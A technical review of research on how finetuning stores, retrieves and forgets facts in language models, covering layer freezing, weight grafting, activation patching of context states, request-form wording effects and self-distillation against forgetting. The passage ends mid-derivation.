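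The experiments used OLMo-7B, finetuned on facts about 20 invented people and 20 cities. In one dataset, the new fact was the first step of the reasoning, as in the example of John Doe and Tokyo. In the other, it was the second step. For example, the model learned "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

When the new fact came first, the informative components were mainly feedforward networks in the early and middle layers at the person's name, and the downstream components were late feedforward networks and attention heads at the last token. When the new fact came second, the informative components were mainly late feedforward networks at the last token, and late attention heads there also stored some of the fact. These resemble the two pathways that the grafting experiments found in other models: enrichment at the name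 and retrieval at the last token.

The researchers tested the scores directly by freezing some of the 32 layers at their pretrained weights during finetuning. The table gives the right answer's average rank among the possible answers. A rank of 0 is best, and random guessing would average about 9.5.

| Layers frozen | Conclusion when the new fact comes first | Conclusion when the new fact comes second |
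| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model learned the training facts perfectly with either block frozen, but where it stored them determined which conclusions it could draw. With the last eight layers frozen, it drew the conclusion about languages almost perfectly, so layers unchanged since pretraining could use a new fact learned in finetuning. This supports the stronger version of the view more directly than any comparison of maps.

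The researchers also finetuned all the layers and then reset some of them. Resetting the last eight left the fact about John Doe's city intact, while resetting the first 24 moved its answer from rank 0 to rank 5.1. Ordinary finetuning therefore stored much of this fact in the earlier layers, which fits the larger weight changes that Fu and colleagues measured there. The late layers also held a usable copy, since after they were reset the model could no longer reach conclusions that needed the new fact as a second step.

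### How a model acquires these structures

Feng and colleagues propose that downstream components form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can then lower its error by using the stored fact, and this trains the downstream components to derive the consequence from the fact. If the consequence comes first in training, the model has no stored fact to use and can only memorise the consequence.

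They tested this with invented relations. They assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained copies of the model on the "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences for 80 people, varying the order, and then taught them only the "dax" facts for 20 new people. Models that had seen the facts before the consequences, or mixed together with them, could usually work out the new people's animals. Models that had seen all the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the training material equally well.

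A further test moved the learned route from one model to another. The researchers took the change in weights from the stage in which the model learned the consequences, and added it to a second model that had learned different pairings of people and cities:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\text{Impl}} - W_F)$$

Here $F$ stands for the original facts, $F'$ for the altered ones and Impl for the consequences of $F$. In the second model, the average rank of the animals that followed from the altered facts improved from 9.1 to 1.1. With a control graft from a model trained only on the consequences, it reached only 8.4. The added weights therefore transferred a way to get from cities to animals, along with some memorised answers from the first model.

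These experiments also weaken the claim that the machinery has to come from pretraining. The researchers call this stage continued pretraining, but it was a small amount of further training on a finished model, and it produced a new route to the answer. Finetuning seems to reuse old machinery when that is enough and to build more when fitting the data requires it.

The results also vary with the learning rate and the model. When the learning rate was raised from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, OLMo-7B still learned the facts but drew clearly worse conclusions from them. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same effects more weakly, and their grafts carried over more memorised answers. Models trained on the consequences first still drew some correct conclusions, which the proposed mechanism doesn't explain.

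### Active and inert facts

The relation may also affect whether finetuning can build on existing knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) call a fact active if it supports further learning, and inert if the model can recall it but cannot build on it in a given task.

They took relations from pretraining, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer a random label. If Europe is labeled "crab" and Asia "zebra", the correct label for Paris is "crab". They finetuned models on the labels of some places, without mentioning continents, and then tested them on other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also choose it for Munich, but only if finetuning has attached the label to something European places share. The prompts presented the labels as details from an invented novel so that they would not contradict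 real facts.

Before finetuning, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could read the original answer from the vector at the subject's last token. They reduced each vector to 16 numbers $z$ and fitted

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

They scored the classifier on subjects it had not seen, gave every answer equal weight however common it was, and subtracted the score for always guessing the most frequent answer. They call the result Pre-linearity. Across 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, Pre-linearity strongly predicted how well the new labels carried over to other subjects. They then controlled for four simpler explanations.

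| Controlled for | Correlation within each model |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| How well the model recalls the original relation | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Number of possible answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Number of subjects in finetuning | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| How often the subjects occur in a large text collection | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| All four together | 0.70 to 0.82 |

Recall alone was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. These fell to 0.40 to 0.58 when the researchers controlled for Pre-linearity. In one model, they replaced the animals with labels from 13 other categories, such as artefacts, and the correlation stayed above 0.9.

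Every model learned its finetuning examples perfectly, including those from relations that didn't carry over. This is probably because finetuning attaches the new label to existing structure when that structure is easy to read from the subject's vector, and otherwise the model memorises the examples one by one. If so, the same model reuses existing structure more for some relations than for others.

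The models' mistakes give this explanation some support. When a finetuned model gave a wrong label, Mehri and Schütze translated it back into the original answer, so "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". This answer was among the classifier's top three for 21.5 per cent of the errors, compared with 8.8 per cent after the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. It was among the pretrained model's top three for 11.5 per cent of the errors, compared with 7.3 per cent after shuffling.

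Still, all of this evidence is correlational. A vector can contain an easily readable answer that the finetuned model never uses, and some unmeasured property of a relation might make it both readable and easy to extend. A direct test would be to remove the directions that the classifier reads and check whether "crab" still carries over to Munich. The study also provides little evidence about attention heads, because the classifier reads the subject's vector before any late head has moved its contents.

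### Old parts with new connections

Even if finetuning keeps the same components, it may connect them differently. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found stable circuits because those studies used tasks the base model could already do. They finetuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks the base models performed poorly on, and traced the circuit at several points in training. The connections in the circuit changed two to three times as much as its components.

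This comparison is biased towards finding that connections change more than components. The researchers kept only the strongest 5 per cent of connections, and a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. Connections near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit with little change to the list of components. The same bias affects the evidence for reuse, because models can share heads even when many of the connections between those heads have changed. Recalling a fact is also a different task from working out a sum, so the amount of rewiring may differ.

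Research on very small models shows how finetuning could change the way a model retrieves stored facts. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a transformer trained on synthetic facts developed separate heads for subjects and relations, and finetuning then reused the same heads for a new task. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that finetuning can make stored facts available without training on each one again, if it covers enough of the wordings in which the model first learned them.

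*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) is further from the reuse view. It analyses a model with one attention head and a feedforward network that already stores the facts. It assumes the feedforward network stays fixed during finetuning, which trains the attention head to infer the relation from examples in the prompt so that the model can look up the right fact. Finetuning therefore teaches the model a new way to retrieve facts it already stores, whereas the reuse view proposes that the model retrieves newly taught facts with its existing machinery.

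Larger models may combine both patterns. The grafting experiments on Gemma and Llama suggest that finetuning mostly kept the existing rule for which positions the heads attend to and changed what the heads write to the residual stream.

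## Why a finetuned fact can be retrieved through one wording and not another

When a finetuned model answers a question wrongly, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it through that question. The four views lead to different expectations about retrieval. If the model adds the fact to the residual stream at the subject's tokens, the fact should be available in any prompt that names the subject, although attention heads still have to read it out. If the model retrieves the fact at the last token, the words just before the answer could determine whether retrieval succeeds. Under the reuse view, a model might also learn how to retrieve facts well before it learns the fact in question.

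### Memorised biographies and failed questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of 100,000 invented people to study this problem. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving the person's date and city of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies, finetuned it on questions about half the people, and asked it the same questions about the other half.

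The model had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99 per cent accuracy. But it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second half. A larger model, longer training and different finetuning settings did not fix this. The model did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and got 33 per cent of them right.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read each detail from the model's final-layer vector at different points in the biography. For the employer, its accuracy was about 2 per cent until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had apparently linked Meta to the combination of birth date, city and university instead of to the person's name, so a question that supplies only the name leaves out most of what the model relies on.

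Giving each person five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy on the questions to 96.6 per cent. The classifier could then identify almost every detail right after the name. Including questions about half of the people in the original training raised accuracy to 86.6 per cent with only one biography per person. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) later found that a model extracts more facts from new documents if it trains on question-answer pairs first.

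Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed partly because it had memorised a text that contained the fact but had hardly learned to associate the fact with the person. Showing that retrieval itself can fail requires comparing two models that have learned the same facts equally well from the same sentences.

### Learning the wording before the fact

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) built such a pair of models in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, invented country-capital pairs and two stages of finetuning.

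In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy was trained on the same facts in five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B.", "Name the capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, and a short dialogue. The two datasets had the same number of tokens. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any difference in how they retrieve the new facts must therefore come from the first stage.

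The researchers tested 300 of the new facts in eight wordings, which they call request forms. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over eight training runs. Except for the statement itself, none of these exact forms appeared in either stage.

| Prompt | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
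| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |

Both models had learned the new facts, since they almost always completed the original statement correctly. But when prompted with the list form, "- Capital of X:", the statement-only model never gave the right answer, while the five-form model gave it for 97.7 per cent of the facts. The statement-only model's wrong answers therefore don't show that it failed to learn the facts.

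The list form differs only by the dash at the start from "Capital of A:", which the five-form model was trained on in the first stage. The two prompts that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with any earlier form, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved only to 0.165 and 0.227. The first stage therefore improved the model's retrieval of new facts mainly through wordings close to those in its training data.

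Weaker learning of the facts probably does not explain the gap. The two models assigned the right answer similar probabilities after the original statement, and training the statement-only model four times as long on the new facts left its accuracy on the list form at zero.

The first stage did not need to teach true facts. When it paired each country with another country's capital, the model later retrieved 64 per cent of the new capitals through the list form. When it taught currencies instead of capitals, the model retrieved 90 per cent of the new capitals. These two datasets used fewer forms than the original and were not matched to it in length, so the percentages are hard to compare. The results still show that much of what carries over does not depend on the particular answers, or even on the relation.

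Writing 5 per cent of the new facts in the five forms also helped, raising list-form accuracy on the rest from zero to 0.381. Rewording the same share as ordinary statements raised it only to 0.003, so the varied wordings have to include the kind of prompt that will be used later.

### The words just before the answer

The statement-only model answered "- Capital of X is" with 0.948 accuracy but failed completely when a colon replaced "is". To study this pattern, Jang and colleagues chose sixteen prompts in advance and counted how many of the final tokens of "The capital of X is" each one shared, treating the country as one token. Average accuracy was 0.02 with one shared token, 0.42 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.97 with four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage at the start of the prompt barely changed accuracy.

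The wording before the ending also affects recall. "The capital in X is" and "The chief city in X is" both end with the same two tokens as the training statement, but accuracy was 0.891 for the first and 0.085 for the second. The model had learned the facts with the word "capital" and often failed to retrieve them through a synonym.

### Swapping the context state

These results suggest that the cause lies in the vector at the last token of the prompt. Jang and colleagues call this vector the context state, because it is the hidden state immediately before the answer. They tested its role in the statement-only model with activation patching:

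1. The model runs on "The capital of X is", which it answers correctly. The experimenter saves the vector at "is" as it enters an early layer, such as layer 4 of 24.
2. The model runs on "- Capital of X:", which it normally fails. At the same layer, the saved vector replaces the one at the colon.
3. The later layers run as usual and produce an answer. The replacement stays in place while the model generates the rest of it.

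Putting the original statement's context state into the list form raised accuracy on the list form from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the original statement from 0.997 to 0.023. Inserting a random vector of the same length did not restore any accuracy, and neither did replacing the vector at the country's name.

To test the usual objection to patching, that the copied vector may already contain the answer, the researchers took the context state from a prompt about a different country. If that vector had contained the other country's capital, the model should have given that capital, but accuracy was still 0.951. With vectors from prompts about currencies and populations, accuracy was 0.946 and 0.928. The model must therefore have retrieved most of the answers in the layers after the swap.

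By layer 6, the useful copied vector reflected a request about some entity as well as the prompt's final word, "is". The simpler explanation, that the vector carries only the final word, is correct at the input to the first layer, where the swap amounts to replacing one token with another. Even at layer 4, the vector from "The weather today is" restored accuracy to 0.734. At layer 6, the vector from that prompt restored it to only 0.018, compared with 0.701 for a vector from a prompt about another country's capital.

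The swap leaves the vectors at the earlier tokens unchanged, so the failing prompt must already have supplied the necessary information about the country. This locates the failure at the last token but doesn't distinguish between enrichment and retrieval there. The swap could have helped attention heads read from the right positions or helped late feedforward networks retrieve the capital, and the researchers did not trace which of them responded.

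### One direction with most of the effect

Much of the context state's effect comes from a single direction. To find it, Jang and colleagues used prompts that name a country but no particular relation, and averaged the context states over many countries:

$$u = \bar{h}(\text{The value of } c \text{ is}) - \bar{h}(\text{The value of } c\text{:})$$

The two prompts differ only in their endings, so $u$ contains nothing specific to capitals. Adding $u$ at a suitable strength to the context state of the list form raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921. For "The capital of X:", accuracy rose from 0.024 to 0.983. A direction from a model trained on birth years worked almost as well for capitals.

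They also tested whether the direction $u$ was necessary. Adding the average difference between the context states of the statement and the list form to the list form's state restores retrieval. When they removed $u$ from this difference and rescaled the remainder, accuracy was only 0.010. Removing other directions equally similar to the difference lowered accuracy less, though the drop was larger when those directions also resembled $u$.

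The construction of $u$ supports reading it as the difference between an ending in "is" and an ending in a colon, rather than as a general signal to retrieve a fact. The model learned its new facts only after "is", so retrieving them depends on that difference. A model that learned facts only after colons might need the opposite direction.

### Shifting the state only during training

The strongest test of this idea changes the context state while the model learns. Jang and colleagues started with the statement-only model from the first stage and trained it on the usual statements about the new facts. At layer 4, they added a shift to the vector just before each answer:

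$$d_f = \bar{h}_4^{\,f} - \bar{h}_4^{\,\text{statement}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_4^{\,f}$ is the average context state for another request form $f$, calculated from the first-stage facts. For each training sentence, they chose the list form, "Capital of X:" or the question form at random, or applied no shift. The text never changed. After training, they removed the shift and tested the model with "The capital of X:".

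| Shift during training | Capitals, Pythia-410M | Capitals, Pythia-1.4B | Capitals, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Birth years, Pythia-410M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.024 | 0.266 | 0.482 | 0.246 |
| In a random direction | 0.100 | 0.332 | 0.722 | 0.445 |
| Toward other request forms | 0.943 | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.983 |

In Pythia-410M, accuracy rose from 0.024 to 0.943 although the model had seen the new facts only in their original wording. Training probably ties each fact to the context states present at the time, so a wider range of states lets more prompts retrieve the fact later. The researchers calculated the shifts from three forms other than the tested one. However, all three end in a colon, as the tested form does, so the result provides little evidence about prompts with very different endings.

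In the five-form model, the list form and the statement still produce similar context states in the later layers, whereas in the statement-only model those states diverge. This suggests that the first stage keeps the states similar, so that training on statements then ties the new facts to a state that the list form can also produce.

### Weaker effects in Qwen and in larger models

Qwen2.5-1.5B depends less on the wording. Its statement-only version already answered 60.3 per cent of the list prompts, and adding the single direction raised this to 99.3 per cent. But the full difference between the two context states still restored accuracy to 94.4 per cent after the researchers removed that direction from it. Swapping in the list form's context state lowered accuracy on the original statement only from 99.9 to 55.0 per cent. Qwen seems to have other ways of retrieving the fact through a list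 entry.

Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B are not much smaller than the Qwen model, yet their statement-only versions answered less than 5 per cent of the list prompts. Jang and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on what a model has already learned about each form in pretraining. The largest model they tested has 1.5 billion parameters, and every fact came from a fixed template, whereas text about real countries would usually express each fact in many ways.

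Some evidence comes from larger models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on new facts. When training repeated one statement per fact, a lenient score that accepted approximate answers was 26 to 28 percentage points above the strict score. Training on restatements, questions and implications of each fact reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. Models of this size still benefit from varied training, though this gap doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt's ending.

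For facts from pretraining, the wording may matter much less. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it after reading the preceding part of the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent.

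These figures support the distinction between learning and retrieval, although the definitions widen the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. But when Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded like the article with more natural ones, they found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. The failures were concentrated among rare facts and reversed questions. Pretraining probably presents most facts in enough wordings to prevent the failures seen in Pythia-410M. Both versions were also complete questions, so they differed less than a statement and a list entry do.

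### Why mixed training works better than two stages

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) applied Allen-Zhu and Li's biography setup to pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The training data had one biography for each of 10,000 invented people and questions about half of them. The models trained either on all the biographies and then the questions (two-stage training) or on both together (mixed training). The test questions were about people who had appeared only in biographies.

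Llama-3.2-3B answered 35.9 per cent of these questions after two-stage training and 74.7 per cent after mixed training. Both versions completed about 97 per cent of the biographical details correctly, so the loss of old facts during finetuning cannot explain the difference. After two-stage training, accuracy was 78.9 per cent for the birth date, which came first in each biography, and 16.4 per cent for the employer, which came fifth. Allen-Zhu and Li's models showed a similar pattern.

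The researchers compared the model's internal vectors just before the answer in a biography and in a question about the same fact. When the fact was the person's job, the similarity between the two vectors passed a threshold for 76 per cent of people after mixed training and 20 per cent after two-stage training. Recall usually failed below the threshold.

This is weaker than causal evidence that mismatched vectors prevent recall, although they interpret it that way. They measured similarity along directions chosen partly for separating failed from successful recall, which builds some of the contrast into the measure. They also took the vectors from layer 26 of 28 in Llama, by which point the model may have retrieved the answer. Two vectors that contain the same answer would look similar for that reason alone. Jang and colleagues avoid both problems by swapping vectors in early layers and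 observing whether the answer changes.

The mismatch also has a different source in each study. In a shorter version of their work, Zhang and colleagues cut the biography down to the name and the one relevant sentence. Most of the mismatch disappeared even though the text was still a statement rather than a question, so the main obstacle was the long text that came before each fact in training. In line with this, the name and relation alone recovered 82 per cent of the full-context accuracy for jobs after mixed training, but only 48 per cent after two-stage training. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the training sentence was short and the obstacle was the prompt's final words.

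Mixed training appears to help because the biographies and questions push the model's vectors in similar directions throughout training. For people whose facts the model later recalled, the gradients from the biographies and questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 1.0. In two-stage training, the similarity stayed below 0.7 even after the questions began. The model had already learned to produce each detail from the text before it when the questions began.

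### When finetuning makes stored facts available

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* gives conditions under which later finetuning on questions works. In its simplified model, pretraining links each subject and answer through one or more relation phrases, such as "was born in" and "comes from". Finetuning then uses a question format that was absent from pretraining, and the theorem concerns facts that are not in the finetuning data.

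Let $|\mathcal{R}|$ be the number of phrases that can express the relation, $K$ the number of phrases used for each common fact in pretraining, and $n$ the number of facts used in finetuning. If $n$ is large enough relative to $|\mathcal{R}|$, and finetuning stops at a suitable point, the error rate on the remaining facts is at most

$$|\mathcal{R}| \exp\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2|\mathcal{R}|^2}\right)$$

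Finetuning has to cover enough of the phrases through which the model first learned its facts. Training on a question about one person links the question format to the phrases that described that person in pretraining. The format can then retrieve facts about other people that the model learned through the same phrases. If finetuning covers too few phrases, the theorem gives a minimum error rate, and the model can still store facts that the question format doesn't retrieve.

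Suppose there are 50 phrases and pretraining used five for each fact. With 1,000 finetuning examples, the bound is about 34 per cent, and with 2,000 it falls to 0.2 per cent. If pretraining used only one phrase per fact, the bound with 2,000 examples is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because the theorem also depends on unspecified constants.

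Experiments support the general trend. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on films and their directors answered more questions about unseen films when pretraining used more phrases and finetuning covered more films. But the proof assumes that all token vectors are at right angles to one another and that part of the feedforward network never changes.

Coverage alone also can't explain Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Their biographies drew each sentence from about 50 templates, and finetuning covered 50,000 people. Applied loosely to these numbers, the formula predicts almost no errors, even with one biography per person. In the theorem's setup, each training sentence contains a single fact and otherwise irrelevant text, so the model can't learn to infer an employer from a birth date and a university. Retrieval after finetuning therefore seems to require both that the first round of training attach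 the fact to the subject and that the question format connect to the way the model learned the relation.

### What one prompt template can locate

Many recall experiments use only prompts that the model answers correctly, often with one template per relation. These experiments can show how the model retrieves a fact through that template. But an attention head that contributes nothing when the model fails on "- Capital of X:" may still be able to retrieve the capital. The context state might not be giving the head the right query.

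The components that seem to store a fact can also change with the wording. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) used several phrasings of each fact to look for the feedforward neurons most responsible for the answer. In LLaMA3-8B, 77 per cent of facts had little overlap between the neurons found with different phrasings, under all three search methods. For these facts, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing had a success score of 0.34 on that phrasing but only 0.04 on the others. Some of the variation may be noise in the search, since the overlap averaged below 20 per cent even for facts they classed as consistent. The low score on other phrasings is better evidence, because it comes from changing the model.

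Results from other tasks differ on how far this problem extends. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of templates whose circuits had almost nothing in common. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a rating instruction changed the circuit only about as much as drawing a new sample of examples. *Query Circuits* (2025) found partial overlap between the circuits for different phrasings of one query. Each circuit had about 500 connections, and 66 of these appeared in every circuit.

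*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages over phrasings to reduce the influence of any single prompt. This works well if the phrasings share a mechanism, but if they use different heads, the average combines two circuits into one that the model never uses as a whole. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing circuits across templates.

A better test for a finetuned fact would identify the heads with one template and then ablate them on prompts with different endings. The statement-only model in Jang and colleagues' study would be a good place to start. An experimenter could find the heads that matter for "The capital of X is", restore retrieval on "- Capital of X:" by adding the single direction, and check whether the restored answer depends on the same heads.

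## Whether finetuning on new facts erases old ones or blocks access to them

Finetuning on new facts can make a model answer wrongly about older facts it used to recall correctly. Training may have erased an old fact by changing the weights that stored it, or the weights may still store the fact while the model fails to retrieve it. Retrieval can also fail for facts learned in finetuning, depending on how the prompt is worded.

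If a finetuned model stops recalling an old fact but later recalls it without further training on that fact, finetuning did not erase it. A method that prevents the forgetting gives weaker evidence that finetuning only blocks access, because it could protect either the stored fact or the model's access to it.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, demonstrated the effect with PaLM 2-S, an earlier Google model. They first had to find out which facts the model could already recall. They put each question, such as "Where is Paris located?", into ten prompts with four random worked examples each. For every prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

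- Highly known: all ten top answers are correct.
- Maybe known: some of the top answers are correct.
- Weakly known: no top answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is correct.

This test measures retrieval, so the model may have stored some of the "unknown" facts but failed to recall them when prompted. The finetuned models correctly answered at most 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions. If there were many such stored facts, finetuning did little to make them accessible.

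The researchers trained a separate model on each category and tested all four on highly known facts that were not in the training data.

| Category used in training | Accuracy on highly known facts, training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 98.7 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Maybe known | 98.4 per cent | 97.5 per cent |
| Weakly known | 95.0 per cent | 73.5 per cent |
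| Unknown | 95.6 per cent | 55.8 per cent |

The damage comes late because models learn unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it.

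Accuracy also fell on seven relations that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could worsen answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learns to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. That would be a form of lost access, but damage to shared weights could produce the same errors.

### Which weights take in the new facts

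Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated learning new facts from learning to answer questions. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and measured forgetting on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93 per cent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

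They then repeated the training with some of the weights frozen.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 1.0 per cent | 94.6 per cent | 93.1 per cent |
| Feedforward networks only | 94.1 per cent | 99.7 per cent | 78.2 per cent |
| All | 94.6 per cent | 99.0 per cent | 78.0 per cent |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9 per cent | 95.8 per cent |

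Attention-only training may have protected the old facts because it taught the model almost no new ones, so the result does not establish that attention learns the format and feedforward networks learn the facts. In finer freezing experiments, models that learned more new facts lost more old ones, whichever weights were trained, which supports this explanation. Training only the feedforward matrices that read from the residual stream taught the model 24 per cent of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 88 per cent. Training only the matrix that writes to the stream taught it 9 per cent and left held-out accuracy at 92 per cent.

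The protection also depends on the model. Kaplan and colleagues report that in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training a single attention matrix prevented forgetting but training the whole attention block did not. The low figures for each feedforward matrix alone do agree with the grafting experiments, in which retrieving new facts required both matrices.

### Self-distillation

Freezing is little use when the aim is to teach new facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tried self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

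$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z/\tau)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second, averaged over token positions, grows as the probabilities computed from the model's logits $z$ diverge from the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 and the temperature $\tau$ was 0.5.

With the distillation penalty, held-out accuracy ended at 91 per cent instead of 78, and the model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts. Four methods that restrain the weights directly, including LoRA, ended between 80 and 83 per cent at their best settings. In a related experiment, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The penalty apparently works by preserving the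 ranking among plausible answers.

The effect was smaller on Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard finetuning ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any run but only 2.6 points below where it started. Self-distillation ended 3.1 points above where it started. The test had only 229 facts, so a single fact changed accuracy by about 0.4 points.

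Self-distillation prevents forgetting but doesn't recover forgotten facts, so it can't show whether finetuning erases facts or blocks access to them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that it may protect both the stored facts and access to them.

### Names that resemble real places

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of forgetting. Finetuning might teach the model to guess, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. To compare these, they taught the model which country each of up to a million invented places was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

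The model learned every new fact, whether the new places had realistic names or random identifiers. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on places with random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every dataset size. A shortage of storage or a general habit of guessing should have caused similar losses in both cases, although the model could have learned to guess only about names that look like place names.

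Two intermediate conditions make that last explanation less likely. The researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before finetuning (cosine) | Fall in accuracy on real places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
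| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer hardly affected the size of the loss. At a million facts, name-like places caused losses of 38 to 41 points whether the countries were real names, invented names or random labels.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the effect to semantic overlap, but the invented names also share tokens with real ones, so similar spelling could explain much of it.

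They also tracked the vector at the last token of each real place's name, in layer 14 of 28. While the model learned the question format, this vector moved by about 5 per cent in every condition, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. The change then grew to 11 per cent with name-like places but stayed near 5 with random identifiers or self-distillation. Enrichment happens at this position, so finetuning could leave the late attention heads intact and still change their input. The drift and the forgetting occur together, but this experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

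### Forgetting in an associative memory

To explain why overlap matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's recall as a single matrix $W$. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. With all vectors written as columns, the memory and the score for an answer are

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

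where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. If all the keys were at right angles, a question about Milan would retrieve only Milan's term. When keys overlap, other facts leak into the score.

Now train the memory on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$. The usual loss is $-\log p_a$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of answer $y$. Its derivative with respect to the score $s_y$ is $p_y - 1$ for the right answer and $p_y$ for any other. Since the derivative of $s_y$ with respect to $W$ is $u_y k_j^{\top}$, the chain rule gives

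$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = (\bar{u} - u_a)\,k_j^{\top}, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

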